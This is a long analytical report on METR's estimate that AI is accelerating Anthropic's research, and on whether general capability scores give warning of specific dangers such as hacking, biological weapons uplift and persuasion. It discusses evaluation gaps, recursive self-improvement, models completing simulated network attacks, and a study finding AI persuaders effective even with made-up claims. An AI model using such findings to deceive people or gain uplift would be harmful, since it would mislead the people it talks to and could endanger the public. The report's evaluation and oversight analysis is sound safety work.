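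METR's estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration. METR thinks the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. A deeper problem with any such index is that the ratio is misleading unless a point is as hard to gain at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

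The estimate also depends on the choice of data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores suggested, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor measure of how fast any developer is actually improving.

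### Was AI the cause?

Growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, could account for the acceleration only if that growth had itself sped up. Larger training runs generally produce better models, but compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth would not change the pace of progress. Suppose that steady growth in compute adds 4 index points a year, and that total progress rises from 7 points a year to 13. The extra 6 points must come from something else. METR, which had Anthropic's compute records for the different parts of training, says it is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

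That finding is about training compute. Better human ideas or faster growth in the supply of chips for experiments could also speed up research. Anthropic had credited people with the jump in ability from earlier models to Mythos Preview in the spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes its statement that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the researchers involved, but said it could not publish the details.

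The Mythos jump falls within the period for which METR measured a factor of 1.9, so that figure includes some progress at Anthropic that AI did not cause. METR agrees that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Its estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI is for October 2026, and METR calls it very uncertain.

Taken literally, the 80% figure implies that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would have progressed 1.2 times as fast without the additional AI help, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives the same figure for Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.5. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but Kwa used data from several months earlier, and both calculations depend on rough guesses.

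METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, so the pace could increase again. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information. It also heard of some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This evidence does not establish that better AI and faster research can keep driving each other without more chips and staff.

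### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

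METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's account is more cautious than thezvi's reading of the report, which is that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published index does. An outsider who saw all the evidence might arrive at a higher estimate than METR's, or just a wider range.

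Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and worsen the risks that concern METR. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

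McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a new training method, which a competitor could copy, but weaker for figures that would only help readers judge whether a speed-up had occurred. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. A second group of outsiders with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing any secrets. The journalist Kelsey Piper has gone further, suggesting that Congress subpoena the material.

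METR's companion review illustrates how much wording can matter when readers cannot see the numbers. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is consistent with the public wording, but someone who read only the public version might have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

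According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

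### Doubts from before and after the report

Most of the sceptical estimates predate METR's investigation. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by the time of writing. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, the later figure means that research as a whole was only about 1.3 times as fast. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 during 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Those expectations make it less likely that METR simply found what it expected to find.

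Ramez Naam objected in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks looked flat, which would be surprising if AI were rapidly taking over research. OpenAI's October figures suggest improvement on at least some such tasks, since its agents completed twice the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that they did in March. Naam also wrote before METR published anything about Anthropic's internal models. His broader complaint, that scores on tidy tasks exaggerate what AI can do in real work, still applies to METR's measurement, which covers only well-specified tasks.

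Combined AI revenue can also appear to accelerate when no individual company is growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic came to account for more of the total, combined growth rose towards Anthropic's rate, which would happen even if neither company was speeding up.

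METR avoided this problem by comparing Anthropic only with its own past, so its result is only weak evidence of the pace at other companies. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers combined may be closer to the pace of the field, but it leaves out other companies' unreleased models, and including unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7 to 1.9.

After the report came out, thezvi concluded that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's numbers are too imprecise to support a date. Its confidence interval alone allows the past year's progress to equal anywhere from 18 months to nearly three years of progress at the earlier pace, and nobody knows how many years at that pace full automation would require.

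## Whether one general score predicts specific dangers

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depends on an index that reduces many abilities to one number, and a time horizon does the same. If a developer's models gain points on such an index twice as fast as before, its staff still don't know whether the models are improving at hacking, biology or neither. Critics can object that these indicators are too coarse to warn of any particular danger. If they are right, the economy proposition, that one general test covers many routes to harm, is doubtful.

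In 2024 Barnes left open whether tasks built for different threat models measure different abilities. She told Filan that they might all mostly test whether a model can "put one foot in front of the other", in which case the choice of threat model would hardly matter. Experience with people is a poor guide here because, as Barnes pointed out, a medical exam predicts fairly well how good a doctor someone will be but is much worse at predicting what a model can do.

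### How closely abilities move together

Much of the relevant data comes from Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assume that the model's score *s* on the benchmark is:

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

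A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. If the slope is 1, a model whose capability is two units above the difficulty scores 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 known scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the fitted values let the researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

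The resulting capability score predicts METR's time horizons well. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest, where the score accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. The samples were small, but averaging many tests seems to help more than choosing one that resembles the target.

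Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks using rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of 15 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The index's correlations with its component benchmarks had a median of 0.90 and a low of 0.46, though some agreement was inevitable because the index is built from them.

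Researchers before 2025 disagreed about how many underlying abilities such scores reflect. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. The blog attributes the conflict partly to tests that covered too few abilities. In a larger 2024 analysis of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. Those models are now so far behind the best ones that the results are mainly of historical interest.

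### Newer models are better at almost everything

These correlations make a general score look more informative than it is. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. If a sample includes both old and new models, the new ones will tend to score higher on both hacking and poetry, even if the two abilities are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose evaluators give many models a general test and a hacking test. On each test, differences in release date contribute 4 units of variance, and differences between models of the same age contribute 1. Among models of the same age, the two scores correlate at only 0.5. The correlation across the whole sample is then (4 + 0.5) / (4 + 1), or 0.9. It would still be 0.8 if the two scores were uncorrelated among models of the same age.

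In this example, release date alone correlates with the hacking score almost as strongly as the general test does (about 0.89 against 0.9). A high correlation across several years of models therefore doesn't show that a general test improves much on release date as a predictor.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. To try to remove the effect of release date, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. The main factor still accounted for 77% of the variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71.

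Krakauer reports that the adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, but he gives the same 0.82 for a different set of eight benchmarks. A factor that accounts for 90% of the variance in these five benchmarks implies an average of about 0.87 before the adjustment, so the true fall was probably larger. After the adjustment, the weakest correlation was 0.47, between school mathematics and graduate-level science.

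Models of the same age therefore seem to differ in general ability. But 19 models is a small sample, and they differ in size as well as age. A developer's large model usually beats its small one at most things, which raises the correlations just as differences in release date do. The newest models in the sample include o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which are now old. Krakauer reports that the general factor weakened to 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, but that result is based on only four models.

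### Abilities that no customer wants

Ordinary abilities might correlate strongly with each other but not with a dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one.

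Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The post found one large factor, which accounted for about half the variance, and a second factor of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second factor were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. The post treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

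Which world we live in matters a lot for dangerous abilities. Hardly any paying customer wants help releasing a pathogen, and developers may try to keep that ability out of their models. In the contingent world, a model's general score could rise for years while this ability barely changed. In the deep world, it would improve along with the model's other abilities, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Hacking would probably improve in either world because it draws on programming, which developers work hard to improve.

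The benchmarks in these studies mostly measure ordinary abilities, such as mathematics and programming, so the studies don't answer Barnes's question directly. In July 2025, METR's list of possible follow-up experiments still included applying its method to tests of dangerous abilities, such as CVE-Bench for cybersecurity and ProtocolQA for laboratory work. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training. Outsiders would find that hard because they don't know what the training data contained.

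### Similar trends at very different levels

Correlation also doesn't measure the gap between two abilities. If one ability always reaches a given level two years after another, the two can be perfectly correlated, yet a warning that treats them as equal will be off by two years.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted published scores on nine benchmarks into time horizons and found large gaps between domains. For software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which would be a lag of nearly two years if each doubling took four months.

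Evaluators can correct for a steady gap between a general score and a specific ability, but they need a domain-specific test to measure the gap and must repeat it in case the gap changes. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving system was improving at only about 0.6 doublings a year, or roughly 1.5-fold. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

The conversions are rough. METR often had only a model's overall percentage on a benchmark, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's software tasks. Some of the human completion times were also estimates. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticises the method for relying on benchmark-specific rules of thumb and strong assumptions, which become more fragile as benchmarks grow more varied and open-ended.

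A time horizon may not be a meaningful measure of some abilities. When METR looked at questions about videos, video length had little effect on whether models answered correctly. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones. We therefore can't simply convert a long horizon in software into a level of skill at something else, such as manipulating people.

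### How far out a threshold date could be

Suppose general scores correlate at 0.9 with scores on a test of one danger. The general score would then account for 81% of the variance in the test scores (0.9 squared). Predictions of the test score from the general score would still typically be off by about 0.44 standard deviations, which is the square root of the remaining 0.19.

Suppose also that the domain score rises by one standard deviation a year. The error is then equivalent to about five months in either direction. If a developer raises the alarm when the general score predicts that a model has reached the dangerous level, about half of such models will already be past it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the developer has to raise the alarm nearly nine months earlier to reduce the chance of being late to 5%.

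| Correlation | Variance unexplained | Typical error (standard deviations) | Typical error in time | Head start for a 5% chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.44 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 0.7 | 51% | 0.71 | 9 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.87 | 10 months | 17 months |

The second row is close to what Krakauer found after removing the effect of release date, and it may be more realistic for comparing models of about the same age. Its typical error of nine months makes a date derived from a general score alone unreliable. If the safeguards take nine months to build, an error that large could use up all the time available.

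The calculation also assumes that the relationship between general and domain scores stays the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. The speedup apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics.

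The exception was WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But if the difference is real, someone who worked out the relationship from older models would have overestimated progress on WeirdML.

### The test in cybersecurity

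Hacking offers the most direct comparison with general autonomy, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures it with time horizons. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results on self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It measured the horizon at 80% success and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). This limit understates what models can do but keeps the results comparable.

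In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. AISI got a doubling time of 4.2 months when it applied the same success rate to METR's software results for roughly the same period.

These differences greatly affect when a threshold would be reached. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would require a 30-fold increase, or just under five doublings. That would take about 39 months at the November rate, 23 months at the February rate and 21 months at the rate from METR's software tasks.

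Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's cyber trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Six tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon precisely, and the longest takes experts only 12 hours. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the existing trends or the start of a faster one.

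AISI's more complex tests also showed rapid progress. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The model started with access to the networks, which had no active defenders. The earlier version had not solved the second simulation, so a cyber score can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

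The general trend does fairly well in this comparison. A forecaster who assumed in November that AI hacking ability was improving as fast as performance on METR's software tasks had since late 2024 would have come much closer to AISI's February estimate than AISI's own estimate of an eight-month doubling time did. But METR had published doubling times of seven months and four months for different periods, and a forecaster could easily have chosen the wrong one. Neither the general trend nor AISI's cyber trends predicted how well the two new models would do.

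It is unclear whether hacking ability had grown faster than general ability. Including Mythos Preview shortens AISI's estimate of METR's doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, which might suggest that the jump was confined to hacking. But METR's tasks were also too short to measure Mythos Preview properly, so general ability may have jumped by just as much.

Cybersecurity is also an easy test for a general score, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and already include some cybersecurity. If the general trend resembles the trend for any specific danger, it should resemble this one. The similarity between the two is good evidence that software time horizons help predict hacking ability, but weak evidence that they help predict how well a model can assist with biological weapons or political manipulation.

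### Knowing when to begin detailed tests

METR has a good reply to the complaint about coarseness. It meant the score to prompt better tests, not to settle how dangerous a model was. In its 2024 protocol, METR conceded that how many hours a task takes a person is not a great measure of abilities relevant to risk, and it wanted to develop separate scores for abilities such as social engineering and software development.

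Deciding when to start detailed tests requires less accuracy than deciding whether a model is safe. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary testing, while a missed danger could do far more harm, so the developer can start testing at a relatively low score. The scale can also be crude. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as on an IQ scale, depend on modelling assumptions and may not be equal steps in ability. That is a serious problem for extrapolating a trend to a date, but deciding when to test only requires that models with higher scores are generally more dangerous.

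The alarm has to come earlier if the correlation is weaker or the detailed tests take longer to prepare. If preparation takes six months and the correlation is 0.9, a developer should start about 15 months before the general score predicts danger. With a correlation of 0.7, the developer should start about 20 months before.

Using one score for many dangers requires a larger margin. With ten dangers and a 5% chance of being late for each, the chance of being late for at least one is about 40% if the errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, reducing that to 5% would require a head start of about 13 months instead of nine, not counting the six months for tests. One general test still takes less work than ten specific ones, but starting the specific tests earlier offsets part of the saving.

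By late 2026, the leading models were so far past METR's one-hour bound that a warning threshold set that low would have flagged all of them. A higher general score does little to help evaluators decide whether such a model needs more tests of hacking or of biology, so they have to rely on domain-specific evaluations. The general score is more useful for models well behind the leaders, because a low result can still justify postponing expensive tests for dangers that require a model to act on its own.

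## Misuse that needs no autonomous system

Some dangers do not require a model to act on its own, and METR's 2024 protocol lists several that it would not detect. A model might be superhuman in a narrow scientific field and make a new kind of weapon possible. It might give advice that lets many more people attempt to engineer a pandemic. It might damage public knowledge, for instance by making convincing fake videos easy to produce. METR calls these risks important and says that evaluators should test for them separately.

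In each case, people do what the model can't. A program that designs molecules doesn't need to plan, browse the web or recover from mistakes if a trained chemist decides what to ask for and makes the result. Such a program could not attempt most of METR's tasks. A model that gives advice only has to answer the next question, because the person asking remembers the goal, notices when something goes wrong and comes back the next day. A model that makes fake videos can make them one at a time, and people can spread them.

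Advice from a model can raise the risk both by improving each attempt and by encouraging more of them. Suppose twenty people will seriously attempt some attack over the next decade, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If the advice doubles each person's chance, the total rises to 33%. If it also leads another twenty people to try, the total rises to 55%. The model could cause this whole increase without completing any task autonomously.

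### A laboratory trial with novices

Experiments with people can measure how much models help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. The researchers told participants what each task should achieve but not how to do it.

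Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

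The trial was imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects.

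Some secondary results favoured AI. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty interval again included no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

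Models did much better on written tests than the trial might suggest. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. These figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that novices use only part of a model's ability. In the laboratory trial, two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

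Testing a model alone could underestimate the danger from a skilled user, who can make up for the model's weaknesses, and overestimate the danger from a novice, who may add new ones. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial could not test this properly, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

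### What newer models might change

The trial also left open whether novices failed because they lacked laboratory skill or because of the advice they received. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step on the computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having got that step right, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

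Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 people had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan. If all of them had, the success rate for the practical work might have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The rest might have done worse than that even with a workable plan, because people who got the plan right were perhaps also better in the laboratory. Still, the result suggests that bad advice accounted for some of the failures. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

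Britain's AI Security Institute had already reported more worrying results in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a relevant procedure when they had AI as when they had only the internet. The institute also said novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That doesn't contradict the Active Site trial, because some novices might have succeeded without the model too.

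The evidence for uplift is stronger for computer-based biology tasks than for laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. The paper describes the laboratory evidence as mixed.

A small November 2026 trial by Reflection, an AI developer, does little to settle the matter. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used its new Beam model with novices who used an existing model, Kimi K3. The novices only wrote plans, and Reflection says the results are not statistically significant. Comparing two models also doesn't show how much either one helps beyond what the internet provides, because both could help novices a great deal with no difference between them. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable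 models.

Even a large effect in such a trial would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Attackers need motives and materials as well as skill, and the trial left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. These forecasts are about a hypothetical result, but a doubling would still be serious, and a general autonomy score might miss the danger.

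### Specialised biological models

Besides chatbots, the AI relevant to biology includes models that scientists train on genetic sequences or molecular structures and use to propose new designs. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to help compose complete working genomes. Sixteen of the designs yielded bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that killed their target.

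Viruses of this kind don't infect people, and human scientists ran the project. The models had almost no general autonomy and could not have rented a server or written a business plan, but in one narrow field they could do something no chatbot was known to have done. The article adds that a relatively small model can do such work if its developers have good biological data, so people who monitor only the largest general models could miss it. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research in this field is moving faster than regulation.

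Specialised models are harder to use than chatbots, which limits who can misuse them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that general AI agents could carry out initial interactions with specialised biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. It recommended targeted tests of whether agents can also use the tools for design.

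General agents are already good at related work. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with software. In a separate test, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully carried out a standard procedure.

A general autonomy score could therefore be some evidence about the risk of misuse by a novice who needs an agent to run the specialised model, but almost none about misuse by an expert who can run it directly. The expert is probably the earlier danger, because an expert has little need for a capable agent.

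### Persuasion in a single conversation

Barnes doubted that a model could do much harm by persuasion before it could make plans, gather resources and learn from its copies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested chatbots that needed none of those abilities (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The chatbots tried to change one person's mind at a time, in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

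In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI moved it by a further 4.6 points. Most of the debaters returned for coaching against the AI, but the coaching did not significantly improve their results. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

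The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. It sent messages of almost 300 words with hardly any delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were poor at telling which persuaders made things up. A persuader can therefore make false claims without losing much persuasiveness.

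AI also outperformed professional canvassers in a final experiment, where participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the opinion experiments again, usually about ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months.

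This partly supports Barnes. A single conversation with a chatbot that out-argues world champions produces a lasting change of about two points on a 100-point scale, so a campaign would need many conversations to have much influence. But copies of a model could hold a million 14-minute conversations in an afternoon, a job that would take a thousand canvassers 29 eight-hour days.

Getting a million people to talk to a chatbot is harder. The study's participants were paid volunteers, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot. But political campaigns and advertisers already employ people who are good at finding an audience. They could find the audience themselves and use the model only for the conversations, so the model would not need to be autonomous.

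### Which thresholds developers reached first

Developers' declarations are another way to check the claim that general autonomy comes before most dangers. If autonomy and AI research gave the first warning, one might expect developers' models to reach the thresholds for those abilities before the thresholds for particular weapons.

Biology was the first field in which OpenAI treated a model as having High capability, in July 2025. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. That month, Anthropic was treating a model as having reached the first of its chemical and biological levels, and it had already strengthened its biology safeguards in 2025. Neither company appears to have declared by then that a model had reached an AI research threshold, though METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's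 early-warning threshold.

This order is weaker evidence against the two indicators than it looks. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their biology safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That precaution doesn't show that the models could give such help, and the Active Site trial found no significant uplift from models of the same period.

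The thresholds also measure different things. A company that sets a low threshold for biology and a high one for AI research will reach the biology threshold first, whichever danger is closer. Comparing OpenAI's levels with Anthropic's has the same problem, because each company drew up its own scale.

Cybersecurity risks may also depend on autonomy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported on a test in which models had to take control of part of a simulated company network, given an objective but no further directions. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours. The network had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. Still, these models combined hacking skill with a good deal of autonomy.

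METR's general score for o3 was, at least roughly, above its old one-hour bound in April 2025, three months before OpenAI's decision about biology. An evaluator who began detailed tests when a model passed that bound would have started before July. But the bound was never meant to cover biological advice, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

The declarations are much stronger evidence against waiting for an AI research threshold before testing anything else. A developer following this policy would still have had no reason to add biology safeguards in September 2026, more than a year after the leading companies became unable to rule out the danger.

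### Leaving other tests to specialists

METR addresses misuse by leaving weapons tests to groups with more of the expertise. Barnes explains in an interview with Filan why such tests are hard for outsiders to build. Evaluators can rerun a software task by resetting the computer, but an experiment on manipulation needs new people each time. Laboratory work is slow and expensive, and a team will struggle to build a hacking task that none of its members understands.

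This is a good reason for METR to concentrate on autonomy, but it doesn't justify a developer skipping the other tests, because this division of labor only works if someone other than METR does them. It also requires the specialists to keep up with new models, which they have found difficult.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running, according to a METR researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). The researcher recommends running such trials about twice a year and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. Recruiting participants can also take a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes inviting over 7,000 people to a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to obtain 527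 usable entries.

The Active Site trial also directly addressed only one threat model, a novice using AI to do laboratory work. The METR researcher considers studies of expert teams essential but expects them to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to score. Evaluators could therefore know least about the most dangerous users.

General scores could help the specialists decide when a result is out of date. The trial began when o3 was among the best models available. Its results appeared in February 2026, the same month METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, nearly eight times o3's. An increase that large is a good reason to run the trial again, though it doesn't show that newer models give better laboratory advice.

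The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could pay for many trials. But the companies' money could also make the lab reluctant to publish bad news about their models, so other evaluators should be able to check its work.

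### When a person launches the attack

Another reply is that tests of autonomy already cover much human misuse, because a person can launch an autonomous attack. METR's protocol also covers systems that hire or manipulate people to work for them.

The reply works for some kinds of misuse and fails for others:

| Misuse | What the model does | What people do | Would an autonomy test cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
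| A criminal sends an agent to break into a company | Finds a way in and overcomes setbacks | Choose the target | Yes |
| An agent hires a laboratory and directs its work | Plans, pays and checks results | Carry out instructions | Yes |
| A novice asks for laboratory advice | Answers questions | Do all the practical work | No |
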